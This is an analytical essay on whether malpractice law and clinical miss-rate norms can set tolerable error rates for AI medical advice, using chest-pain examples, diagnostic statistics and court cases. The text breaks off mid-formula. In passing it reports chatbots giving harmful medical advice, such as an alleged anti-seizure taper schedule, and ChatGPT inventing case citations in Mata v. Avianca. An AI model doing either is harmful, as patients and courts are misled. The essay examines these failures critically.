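# Whether professional error norms can set acceptable error rates for AI advice

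## What counts as an error, a harm and negligence

Every profession that gives advice makes mistakes and has ways of deciding which ones to tolerate. Doctors, lawyers and surveyors answer to courts, written guidelines and colleagues who review their work. Many people now take medical advice from AI systems, which also make mistakes, and hospitals and regulators have to decide how many are too many. They could adopt the professions' standards, but whether that can work depends first on what counts as a mistake.

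Suppose a 52-year-old man is having a heart attack and has had an ache across his chest since the morning. He describes the ache to an AI assistant and mentions that he moved furniture at the weekend. The assistant replies that the pain is probably muscular, and he takes a painkiller and goes to bed.

The story so far doesn't give enough detail to judge whether that was an acceptable mistake. We would need to know what he typed, including whether he left out the sweating or the pain in his arm, and what a competent doctor or nurse would have concluded from the same words without examining him. We would also need to know whether the reply told him when to call an ambulance, and whether going to the hospital that evening would have saved any heart muscle. It also matters how many other people with chest pain the assistant reassured that week, and how many of them were fine.

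A dispute like this reached the courts in July 2026, when a Florida pastor named Scott Winters sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). He alleges that the chatbot advised him to stay home and limit his movement during a run of dizzy spells, and later described a tenderness in his groin as likely not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a license, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports. OpenAI's spokesman replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never substitute for medical care. So the two sides disagree about whether a doctor's standards apply at all, as well as about the facts.

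### Four things that people run together

Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn that even experienced clinicians sometimes confuse error, harm, preventable harm and negligence. Their paper, *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, is a guideline for reporting research on medical mistakes.

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) defined an error as the failure to complete a planned action as intended, or the use of a wrong plan. This definition is based on how the work was done. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) instead defined diagnostic error by the result, as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem or to communicate it to the patient. The man with chest pain suffered an error under this second definition, however sensible the reply was. The definition also includes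 what the literature calls no-fault errors, where the disease presents unusually or the patient gives misleading information.

Judging AI advice by its result is more practical than judging it by the process behind it, because outsiders can compare the advice with what the patient turned out to have but can't easily inspect how the model arrived at it. An error is therefore advice that turned out to be wrong, and the error rate is the share of cases in which that happened. The rate means little unless readers also know what the scorer counted as wrong and which cases the rate covers.

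The chest-pain reply was mainly an error of omission, because it didn't tell the man to get the emergency care he needed. An error of commission is advice that nobody should have given. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an alleged example, in which the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering a woman off her anti-seizure medicine. Griffey and colleagues explain that the Global Trigger Tool, a method for finding harm in patient records, excludes omissions, so a hospital that audited its AI this way would not count the man with chest pain. The older method of the Harvard Medical Practice Study does include omissions, but it would count him only if he died, left hospital disabled or had to stay longer.

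Harm is separate from error. The Institute of Medicine defines an "adverse event" as an injury caused by medical management rather than by the patient's underlying condition. The AI did not cause the heart attack, so the harm from its reply is the extra damage done during the hours the man stayed in bed. If he would have waited until morning anyway, the reply may have done no harm.

Harm can also occur without error. A patient with no history of allergy may react badly to an antibiotic even though nobody made a mistake. If the patient's record documented an allergy and the prescriber never looked, the same reaction is the result of an error, and FSU College of Medicine's *Patient Safety Definitions* adds that a repeat reaction might count as negligent. An error that causes no injury, through luck or because someone caught it early, is called a near miss. In an example from PSNet's *Adverse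 Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a nurse hands a patient his roommate's pills, and he notices that they are not his and alerts her.

Preventability is the hardest of the four ideas to define. Nabhan, Elraiyah and colleagues (2012), in *What is preventable harm in healthcare?*, found seven definitions in use. The most common defines preventable harm as harm with an identifiable, modifiable cause, which the reviewers concede is close to circular. Some writers count any harm that followed a departure from guidelines, and a few treat all harm as preventable. The people who make these judgments usually know the outcome already, and *What do family physicians consider an error?* describes how that knowledge affects their view of the events that led to it.

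Which harms count as preventable also changes over time. PSNet gives the example of bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. Once researchers had published an effective set of precautions, reviewers might have begun to regard every such infection as preventable. With AI, this could happen fast. If this year's model asks about pain in the arm and last year's did not, some harms at a hospital still using last year's model now count as preventable, even though the hospital has changed nothing.

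Negligence is a failure to meet the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same circumstances. A bad result does not prove negligence, because negligence concerns what the professional did. PSNet gives two cases from the Harvard study. In one, a patient had a stroke during angiography, an imaging test of the arteries. The patient needed the test and was not at high risk of a stroke, and the doctors performed it properly, so the reviewers found harm without negligence. In the other, a physician examined only part of the bowel of a man with rectal bleeding, found nothing, and kept reassuring him while the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later the man had colon cancer that had spread to his liver, and the reviewers blamed substandard care. *Professional to use Skilled Persons Ordinary Care* summarises English cases in which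 showing that another expert would have given a different answer is usually not enough to prove negligence.

A chatbot's reply fits awkwardly here, since negligence is a judgment on people and organisations. The candidates are the developer, the hospital that installed the system and the clinician who relied on it. How to divide responsibility among them remains unresolved, according to Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*

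The four counts can differ widely, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult an assistant that either sends each person to emergency care or reassures them.

| What one counts | Out of 1,000 consultations |
|---|---|
| Errors: the advice turned out wrong | 200 |
| Harmful errors: the wrong advice left the person worse off | 8 |
| Preventable harms: an available precaution would have averted the injury | 5 |
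| Harms due to negligence: someone's conduct fell below the standard of care | 2 |

Of the 200 errors, 190 are false alarms and 10 are heart attacks that the assistant took for something minor. Most of the false alarms cost an evening in a waiting room, but two people bleed after an invasive test that they did not need. Of the ten people with heart attacks, four go to hospital anyway and arrive in time; six wait, and lose heart muscle. That makes eight harmful errors. Three of the six who waited had symptoms so unusual that any careful adviser would have missed them, which leaves five preventable harms. In two of those five, the developer knew from its own testing that the assistant tended to drop its warnings in long conversations, and released it regardless. (The developer was equally careless toward everyone else whose warning vanished. Those people were lucky, and they do not appear in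 the last row.)

The same thousand conversations therefore give an error rate of 20% and a rate of negligent harm of 0.2%, and either figure could appear in a headline. Comparing rates from different rows is misleading. Setting doctors' negligence rate against an AI's error rate makes the AI look unfairly bad, while setting doctors' error rate against the AI's negligence rate makes it look unfairly good. The figures in the lower rows are also less certain than they look, because trained reviewers of the same hospital records usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event took place, according to PSNet.

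### Four rates from one table

The first row of that table combines false alarms and missed heart attacks, but the two errors matter differently to someone with chest pain. The two-by-two table below separates them for the same 1,000 people, 50 of whom are having a heart attack.

| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to emergency care | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Reassured | 10 | 760 | 770 |
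| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of it, using the standard formulas set out in *%diag_test*, a paper on software for evaluating diagnostic tests:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the adviser catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of people without it whom the adviser correctly reassures: 760 of 950, also 80%.
- The false omission rate is the share of "nothing found" results that are wrong: 10 of 770, or 1.3%.
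- The false discovery rate is the share of "something found" results that are wrong: 190 of 230, or 83%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated within the columns, which group patients by what they have, and the other two measures within the rows, which group them by what the adviser said. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that almost 99% of its assistant's reassurances are correct, while a cardiologist could truthfully reply that it misses one heart attack in five. In both figures, the errors are the same ten people, who had heart attacks but were reassured.

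"Miss rate" has more than one meaning. *TRIAGE*, a review of ways to evaluate diagnostic AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), uses it for the share of sick people whom a test overlooks, which would be 20% in this example. Below, it means the share of people reassured or sent home who turn out to have the dangerous condition, which is 1.3%.

Overall accuracy is a worse guide than any of the four. The assistant above is right 80% of the time. A program that told everybody the pain was muscular would be right 95% of the time and have perfect specificity, but it would catch no heart attacks. Gitau makes the same point about bone marrow samples, where a model can score well on the abundant ordinary cells while failing on the rare ones that decide the diagnosis. False alarms are also a problem when a condition is rare, because even a low false-positive rate can produce more of them than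 a clinic can handle. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) raises this difficulty for software that looks for early cancer in the gullet.

Two of the four rates also depend heavily on who is asking. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, sensitivity and specificity stay broadly stable as a disease becomes more or less common, but the reliability of a positive or negative result does not. If the same assistant were used in a hospital waiting room where 200 of every 1,000 people are having a heart attack, it would catch 160 of them and wrongly reassure the other 40, while correctly reassuring 640 people who are well. Its false omission rate would rise from 1.3% to 5.9%, and its false discovery rate would fall from 83% to 50%.

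It follows that a limit on the false omission rate is partly a limit on where one may use the adviser. *The Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spatial Care Path*, a paper on testing for the virus, calls the crossing point a prevalence boundary: the level of disease at which false omissions exceed the risk that the user has chosen to tolerate. With prevalence *p*, the false omission rate is

*p* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity].

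For the assistant above and a tolerance of 5%, the boundary falls at a prevalence of about 17%. The formula doesn't determine the tolerance, so somebody has to choose it. The paper also mistakenly describes a 5% false omission rate as one diagnosis in twenty missed. That rate means that one reassurance in twenty is wrong. The share of diagnoses missed can be far higher, as the example of one missed heart attack in five shows.

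Counting errors this way assumes that someone knows each patient's true diagnosis. For a heart attack, blood tests and later events usually settle this. The diagnosis can be less certain in Gitau's field. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, and experienced specialists disagree about which cells are plasma cells. For a patient near that threshold, an AI answer counted as wrong can simply be one that differed from the judgment of whoever labelled the sample.

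### Who needs a limit, and where they might borrow one

A hospital committee considering the assistant has to think about beds and staff, so 190 needless visits for every 40 necessary ones may concern it as much as the ten misses. It can also have a nurse check the advice, though people who check machines tend to trust them too readily. A regulator has to write one rule for a product that many clinics and homes will use, so it has reason to prefer sensitivity and specificity, which vary less from place to place.

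Developers see the total number of errors across all their users. OpenAI has reported that 40 million users ask ChatGPT healthcare questions every day, according to ARY News. Any single clinic would be very pleased if only one in 100,000 patients received false reassurance in an emergency, but the same rate among these users would affect 400 people a day.

The man at home who is worried about his chest wants to know how likely the AI's reassurance is to be wrong for people like him, and what else he could do. If he could reach a nurse by phone in five minutes, even a small risk from relying on the AI is not worth taking. The same risk may be worth taking if his only alternative is to guess.

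If professional norms could supply the limit, all of them would have somewhere to start. A professional norm is a rule or settled expectation that a profession, and the courts and regulators that oversee it, use to judge whether work was good enough. Three kinds matter here. Legal standards of conduct compare what somebody did with what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done, so a court applying them would look at how the chest-pain reply was produced. Numerical limits, which appear in some clinical guidelines, set a tolerable level of risk, such as the share of people sent home who may turn out to be ill. Checking practices, such as second opinions, assume that individuals will err and try to catch the mistake before it reaches the patient, which works only if the checker does not make the same one. The National Academies give an example in which a radiologist reports nothing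 significant on a chest X-ray, but a primary care clinician looks at the same image and spots something that needs following up. The second look gets the patient the right diagnosis without lowering the radiologist's error rate.

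## Whether malpractice law supplies an error rate

Malpractice law is hard to turn into a percentage limit on an AI's errors, though a hospital committee might well look there first because courts have ruled on doctors' mistakes for centuries. The law provides a detailed method for deciding whether a particular doctor was at fault in treating a particular patient.

Suppose the man with the aching chest had called his family doctor instead of asking an AI assistant, and the doctor had told him to take a painkiller and rest. To win a negligence claim, he would have to prove four things: that the doctor owed him a duty of care, which is rarely disputed; that the doctor breached that duty by giving advice below the standard of care; that proper advice would have spared him the injury (causation); and that he suffered damage, in this case the lost heart muscle.

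In England, the patient has to prove both breach and causation on the balance of probabilities (Berz 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). He can therefore lose even if the doctor was careless. If going to hospital that evening would have given him only a 40% chance of saving the muscle, the court would ordinarily find that the bad advice probably made no difference, and he would get nothing.

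### How courts judge a mistake

Breach is the element of a claim closest to the committee's question. The leading English case is Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). The patient had electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to set off a seizure. The hospital gave him no relaxant drug and did not hold him down, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time disagreed about those precautions, and he lost. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper.

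So two doctors can give the same patient opposite advice, one of them can turn out to be wrong, and neither need be negligent.

Under Bolam alone, a profession could excuse a bad practice by agreeing on it. Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997) partly prevented this by requiring accepted practice to have a logical and defensible basis. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a breathing tube into a child who later died, and the House of Lords held that the view against doing so was defensible. Berz cites Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority (1999), in which the court applied the same test and found it indefensible not to refer a patient, even though the chance of serious harm was small.

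American courts have also moved away from simply deferring to custom, and they did so earlier outside medicine. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled on the T.J. Hooper, a tug that had put to sea in 1928 without a working radio and missed the storm warnings. Hand conceded that coastal carriers had no general custom of carrying radios but still found the owners negligent. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) traces American courts' current suspicion of the defence that everybody does it to this case.

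Courts traditionally deferred more to doctors than to tug owners, because following professional custom was usually enough to protect a doctor from liability. In May 2024, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved a new restatement of malpractice law. The restatement defines reasonable care by what similar providers regard as competent in the same or similar circumstances, but it lets a jury find that a customary practice was not good enough. That brings American law closer to Bolam as Bolitho modified it.

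None of these tests involves counting a doctor's other cases. Two hypothetical doctors each see 1,000 people with chest pain. Dr Adams misses five heart attacks, all with symptoms that would have misled any careful colleague. Dr Brown misses one, because she didn't look at the heart tracing on her desk. Dr Brown is negligent and Dr Adams is not, although Dr Adams's error rate is five times as high. An employer might reasonably want to know about both doctors, but a court hearing a claim from one of Dr Adams's patients would examine how Dr Adams treated that patient.

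### The numbers that malpractice law does contain

The balance of probabilities, which courts sometimes express as 51%, describes how sure the court must be before it finds for the patient. It has no bearing on how often doctors may be wrong.

In XYZ v Schering Health Care (2002), a case about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury, the court considered whether claimants could prove causation by showing that the pill had doubled their risk. If 10 women in 100,000 would have been injured anyway and 20 are injured on the drug, the drug accounts for half of the cases among those who took it. If the risk more than doubles, the drug is more likely than not to have caused any one woman's injury. Berz describes judges as persistently reluctant to accept this kind of inference in place of direct proof, since a figure for a population doesn't establish what happened to one person.

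The smallest figure comes from the law of consent. In Chester v Afshar (2004) a surgeon lost because he had not warned a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. Doctors have to disclose any risk that a reasonable person would consider significant, including a small risk of a grave outcome. This duty could eventually require doctors to tell patients about an AI's errors. Berz suggests that if a hospital knows its system is less reliable for a particular group, a patient from that group may be entitled to be told. The patient could then refuse, but a duty to disclose the error rate doesn't limit how high that rate can be.

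A more promising source is the weighing that lies behind the idea of reasonable care. Courts consider how likely the harm was, how serious it would have been, how burdensome the precaution was and how useful the activity is. Hand later put part of this into algebra, in a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would have prevented and *L* the size of the loss.

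The formula can yield an error rate when given invented figures. Suppose a missed heart attack does a patient harm equivalent to $100,000, and a clinic sees 1,000 people with chest pain. A $50 blood test for everyone costs $50,000 and catches four heart attacks that the doctors would otherwise miss, which saves $400,000, so omitting the test is negligent. A $1,000 scan for everyone costs $1 million and catches one more, which saves $100,000, so the clinic may omit the scan. Under the formula, one miss per 1,000 patients is therefore acceptable.

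If the price of the scan then falls to $80, scanning everyone costs $80,000, and the same remaining miss is now negligent. The tolerated error rate depended on prices and available precautions, and held only while those stayed the same. It also depended on the value someone assigned to a damaged heart. English courts don't calculate in this way; Berz describes their version as a framework for judgment, with no formula. But a committee that wanted to derive an error rate from negligence law would have to specify the prices, the available precautions and the value of the harm.

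English judges increasingly treat clinical guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice, particularly those from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service. Doctors who follow a guideline are usually in a strong position, but they need an explanation if they depart from it. A numerical limit in a guideline can therefore influence a verdict, though the guideline's writers chose that number.

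### Why the number of lawsuits is not a tolerance

The committee might try to infer the limit of acceptable error from how often patients sue. If very few do, perhaps society tolerates the mistakes that go unchallenged, and the rate of claims marks that limit.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study is good evidence that malpractice law does not supply an error rate. Its researchers reviewed about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 and compared them with malpractice claims. They identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, of whom eight had sued. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated that about 1.5% of such patients had sued.

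They also estimated that the state's hospitals had caused about 27,000 negligent injuries that year, against some 3,600 malpractice claims. The 1.5% of those injuries that led to claims would account for roughly 400 of the claims, so the other 3,200 or so must have come from patients who, in the reviewers' opinion, had not suffered a negligent injury.

Later work found much the same. Using 1992 records from Utah and Colorado, Studdert and colleagues reported that 97% of patients injured by negligence made no claim. In 2006 another team led by Studdert examined 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judged that 37% involved no error. Payment tracked merit better than filing did, since 73% of the claims involving injury from an error ended in compensation, but so did 28% of the claims that involved no error.

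Injured patients may never sue, either because they don't learn that anyone made a mistake or because the injury is too small to interest a lawyer who works for a share of the damages. Neither reason means that they consent to the error, so the claim rate doesn't measure how much error the public tolerates. A hospital could lower its claim rate by hiding its errors, without making the public any more tolerant of them.

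The gap could be even wider for AI advice. A man who slept through a heart attack because a chatbot reassured him, and recovered with a weaker heart, may never connect the damage to the advice. But his chat history preserves exactly what he typed and what the chatbot replied, which is better evidence than most people have of a phone call with their doctor.

### When the advice comes from an AI

Negligence law applies to the conduct of legal persons, and an AI system isn't one. The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed in 2018 that courts should judge an autonomous system's act as they would a person's if the manufacturer can show that the system is safer on average than a reasonable person. The chest-pain reply would then be faulty if a competent human adviser would have done better given the same words. Abbott argued that as machines improved, people should have to meet the standard of a "reasonable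 computer".

Froomkin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from existing malpractice law, which they argue will eventually require doctors to use AI. Citing the T.J. Hooper case, they reason that courts expect professionals to adopt technology that makes their work safer. Once an AI is demonstrably better at some diagnosis, a doctor who doesn't use it will have no good defense when a patient is harmed. Insurers and hospitals will then insist on its use. Overruling the AI will also be legally risky, because a doctor who does so and is wrong will have rejected the source with the better record.

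They expect a period in which doctor and machine together outperform either alone, which would make the combination the standard of care. But if the AI alone later does just as well, the doctor's contribution will no longer be necessary. This worries them enough that they propose changing malpractice law to require meaningful human participation.

Even if this argument about where malpractice law is heading is correct, it gives the committee only a way to compare error rates, not an acceptable rate. If doctors miss 20 heart attacks per 1,000 patients and the AI misses 15, the AI becomes the standard. If a newer model misses 10, a hospital that keeps the old one would no longer meet the standard, even though its error rate has not changed.

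Froomkin and colleagues also use a loose test of superiority. They count an AI as superior if its accuracy is greater to a statistically significant degree, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. In a large enough sample, a trivial advantage passes that test. If doctors and an AI each assessed a million patients, and the doctors made 20,000 errors and the AI 19,600, the difference would be statistically significant but would amount to only four patients in 10,000. It's hard to believe that a court would fault a doctor for forgoing that. For simplicity, they also assume that the better machine is no worse on either false alarms or misses, but many real choices reduce one and increase the other.

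Berz rejects the idea that statistical superiority alone creates a duty. She discusses analytical software that reads scans and patient data, not generative chatbots. She argues that a doctor would need to know how likely the system is to be wrong for patients like the one being treated, and whether relying on it would be better or worse than relying on the doctor's own judgment, but often can't find out. The doctor can't learn either from a good average score, which may come from patients unlike the doctor's own. Berz cites research in which hospital prediction models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

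On her account, the duty also requires that an authorized institution has validated and endorsed the tool, and that the doctor has enough information about the tool and its individual outputs to make an informed judgment. Much of the responsibility then moves to the people who design, approve and endorse these systems. She adds that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose records within its control, so a hospital shouldn't expect to benefit from having no log of what its AI advised.

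Both sides expect that doctors will sometimes have to use AI, but they differ over what triggers the duty. Berz's account better describes how English judges reason, because they already look to bodies such as NICE for what reasonable doctors do. Her factual objections will weaken, though, as hospitals test better systems on their own patients. Once a tool has good local evidence and official backing, the two accounts give nearly the same answer. Six years after the prediction, Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) still said only that the standard of care "may evolve" to include AI.

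Patients may also be able to sue the maker under product liability, which doesn't always require proof that anyone was careless. The European Union has revised its product liability directive to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court can presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The EU has withdrawn a companion proposal on AI and fault-based claims that would have gone further.

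Product liability law shifts attention from one doctor's conduct to the product, where an error rate matters more. Before releasing an assistant, a developer can measure how often it reassures people who are having heart attacks. Releasing it with that knowledge is a decision about everyone who will use it. But the EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't fix the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. A court would have to work that out from the product's presentation, its foreseeable uses and its intended users.

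### What jurors do with an error rate

Even if the law has no error rate of its own, a lawyer can present one to a jury. Bernstein and colleagues tested the effect of this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. Two groups, of 652 and 682 people, acted as jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist over a missed abnormality, which was a brain bleed in one version of the case and lung cancer in the other.

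The researchers randomly assigned the jurors to five conditions, and the radiologist made the same error in each. In one condition, the radiologist used no AI. In two, the AI also found nothing, and jurors in one of these learned its false omission rate. In the other two, the AI flagged the abnormality but the radiologist disagreed, and jurors in one of these learned that the AI's false discovery rate was 50%.

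Jurors sided with the patient more readily when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. Disclosing the AI's 50% false discovery rate helped the radiologist. Jurors could use the figure to judge how reliable the AI's warning was, though not how skilled she was or how carefully she had read the scan. Without the figure, a juror who knows that the patient was ill can easily imagine that the flag settled the matter and that the radiologist ignored it. With it, the juror knows that half the scans the AI flags show nothing wrong, so radiologists have to dismiss many flags to do their job properly, and this was one that she dismissed wrongly.

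The AI's unreliability was therefore part of her defence. That defence is reasonable but limited, because the false discovery rate depends on how common the condition is among the patients scanned, as well as on the software. In a hospital where far more patients had the condition, a larger share of the same AI's flags would be right, and a radiologist who overruled one would have a much weaker defence.

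A hospital worried about lawsuits also has an awkward incentive to use an AI that raises many false alarms, because doctors could more easily justify ignoring it.

A follow-up in Nature Health, with 282 participants, varied whether the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available, or twice, first alone and then again after seeing the result. Jurors were more lenient when she had read it twice, although she missed the same abnormality in both cases. They were responding to her diligence, much as the legal test requires. Whether a second look catches many errors is a separate question, and the answer depends on how people behave after seeing an AI's result.

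Participants in the experiments read short summaries. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions, and they argue with one another before they vote, so the experiments are better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts.

### Who should pay

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a framework on liability for clinical AI. The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and it criticizes the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses determine which party covers the other's losses if a patient sues. The AMA objects that people expect physicians to stand between the software and the patient, even though much of the software's development and deployment is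 outside physicians' control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

Two weeks later the group went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Under the policy, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product would be liable for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

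The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from the shield, but one of its examples is hard to dismiss. An AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician has no way to check the information it used. It would be strange to call that physician careless. However, the shield could also cover a physician who could have checked but didn't, unless legislators define "used as intended" carefully.

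Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, arguing that flaws are hard to see from outside. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices, and opposes monitoring after release that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. If both groups got their way, it isn't clear who would measure the error rate, and without that measurement jurors would have no rate to consider.

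Contracts can already determine who pays. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. On that account, the outcome depended on the agreement, and the tool's error rate would not have changed it. A developer whose chatbot talks directly to patients has no doctor to leave the decision to, though OpenAI attempted something similar when it responded to the Florida pastor that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are now concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

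Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, was an early and public example of how the legal profession treats unchecked AI advice. Two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and at first stood by the citations when the other side couldn't find the decisions. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object in principle to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but the rules of court made them responsible for the accuracy of what they filed, and they could have looked up each case in a few minutes. Showing that ChatGPT's citations were usually genuine would not have helped them, and a lawyer today whose software invents one citation in 10,000 has the same duty to check.

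## Professional limits that are stated as numbers

Some professional bodies publish a tolerable miss rate. The best-documented one covers people with chest pain who have gone to hospital.

In June 2018 the board of the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) approved a policy on adults with a suspected heart attack whose heart tracing lacks ST elevation, the pattern that calls for immediate treatment. Schnittke (2026), in *From Haystack to Needle*, quotes the committee's assumption that most patients and providers would accept a missed diagnosis rate of 1% to 2%. A miss here means a major adverse cardiac event within 30 days: a death, a heart attack or a revascularization (a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery). At that rate, 10 to 20 of every 1,000 such patients doctors send home may have one.

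The limit assumes the work-up described in ACEP's *Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes*. Doctors can use the HEART score, which gives points for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A score of 3 or less predicts a miss rate of 0% to 2%. With conventional troponin tests, doctors take a second sample three hours after the first. They then arrange follow-up within one to two weeks, or consider more tests or observation if follow-up isn't available.

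ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018) explains why the committee went as high as 2%. Most emergency physicians aim for less than 1%, but the committee thought 2% more realistic and doubted that further testing does more good than harm once the risk is that low. Jerry Jones, an emergency physician, objected in the comments that doctors should aim for zero, even though it is unattainable, because aiming for 2% will only produce rates above 2%. He may be right about how people respond to targets, but a doctor who insisted on zero risk could never send anyone home.

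Cardiologists chose a stricter figure three years later. The American College of Cardiology's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021) defines low risk as a less than 1% chance of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days. The recommendations in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* describe discharging these patients without urgent cardiac testing as reasonable. A patient with a 1.5% risk therefore falls within ACEP's limit but isn't low-risk under the cardiologists' definition.

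### What the 2% is a share of

Doctors also quote 2% as the share of heart attacks that emergency departments miss, which is a different quantity. If 100 of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack and doctors miss 2% of those, they send home two patients with heart attacks and about 900 without. The miss rate among the people sent home is then 0.2%, a tenth of ACEP's upper limit. *Stress Tests Part 1*, an article on the emergency medicine blog First10EM, attributes much of the confusion to this change of denominator.

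An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Time to Move On* (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019) describes a 65-year-old man with two weeks of chest pressure on exertion. If he sees his cardiologist, who schedules a procedure for the following week and opens a blocked artery, everyone regards his care as a success. If he goes to an emergency department instead, and the doctors send him home to have the same procedure a week later, researchers count his case as a missed cardiac event.

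What counts as a miss can change the miss rate several times over. First10EM's author obtained a breakdown of the results for 870 patients with low HEART scores in a 2013 study. Fifteen (1.7%) had a major cardiac event, and nine (1.0%) had a heart attack. Six of the nine had it on the day they came in, when a second troponin test would probably have caught it. Excluding those six leaves three (0.3%), and only this last rate is below the cardiologists' 1%.

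### What emergency clinicians accept

Surveys suggest that most providers don't agree with ACEP's figure, although its committee assumed they would. *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013) surveyed clinicians five years before the policy, and most wanted a risk below 1%. *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home* (Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues, 2021) put the same question to people at a 2018 conference in Las Vegas, shortly before the policy. Respondents imagined a fit person of 50 to 60 and picked the highest rate of missed events they would accept, from eight options between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20.

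Of the 509 who answered, 241 (47%) were comfortable only with 0.01% or 0.1%. Another 148 (29%) chose 1% or 2%, and only 32 would accept 2% or more. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the survey at the 2021 conference and found no sign that the policy had changed minds. Half of the 126 respondents chose 0.01% or 0.1%, and 31% chose 1% or 2%. These respondents were a small, self-selected part of an online audience of 2,187.

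The answers may depend partly on the options offered. *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* reports another survey, in which participants imagined that the patient was a family member. Emergency staff in that survey would accept a 1% miss rate for nearly every dangerous diagnosis. But 1% was the middle of five options, whereas the conference survey offered four options below 1%. Samuels and colleagues also suspect that the word "missed" makes clinicians think of lawsuits and poor practice.

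Fear of blame seems to affect whether doctors admit patients. *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (Brooker, Hastings and colleagues, 2015) reports 259 responses from emergency physicians surveyed as they were admitting patients with possible heart trouble. In 30% of cases, the physician said they would not have admitted the patient if there had been no legal risk. In 29%, they said they would not have done so if a miss rate of 1% to 2% had been acceptable. So a published limit could change what doctors do, even if it is looser than the one they would choose in a survey, because they would know that colleagues will not hold a rare miss against them.

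Keeping people in hospital as a precaution also has dangers, including infections, falls and unnecessary procedures. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 164 hospital patients suffers a preventable event that contributes to their death. A fit 55-year-old under observation for chest pain surely faces much less danger than the average inpatient. But even a twentieth of that risk would be about 1 in 3,300, which is higher than the 1 in 10,000 chance of a missed event that 72 of the respondents gave as their limit.

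### Deriving a limit

Surveys record what people will tolerate, whereas *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives a method for calculating when testing helps the patient. The method produces a testing threshold, the probability of disease below which the doctor should neither test nor treat.

In its simplest form, let *p* be the chance that a patient has the disease, *B* the harm averted by finding it in someone who has it, and *H* the average harm that testing does to each person tested. Testing is worthwhile if

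*p* × *B* > *H*,

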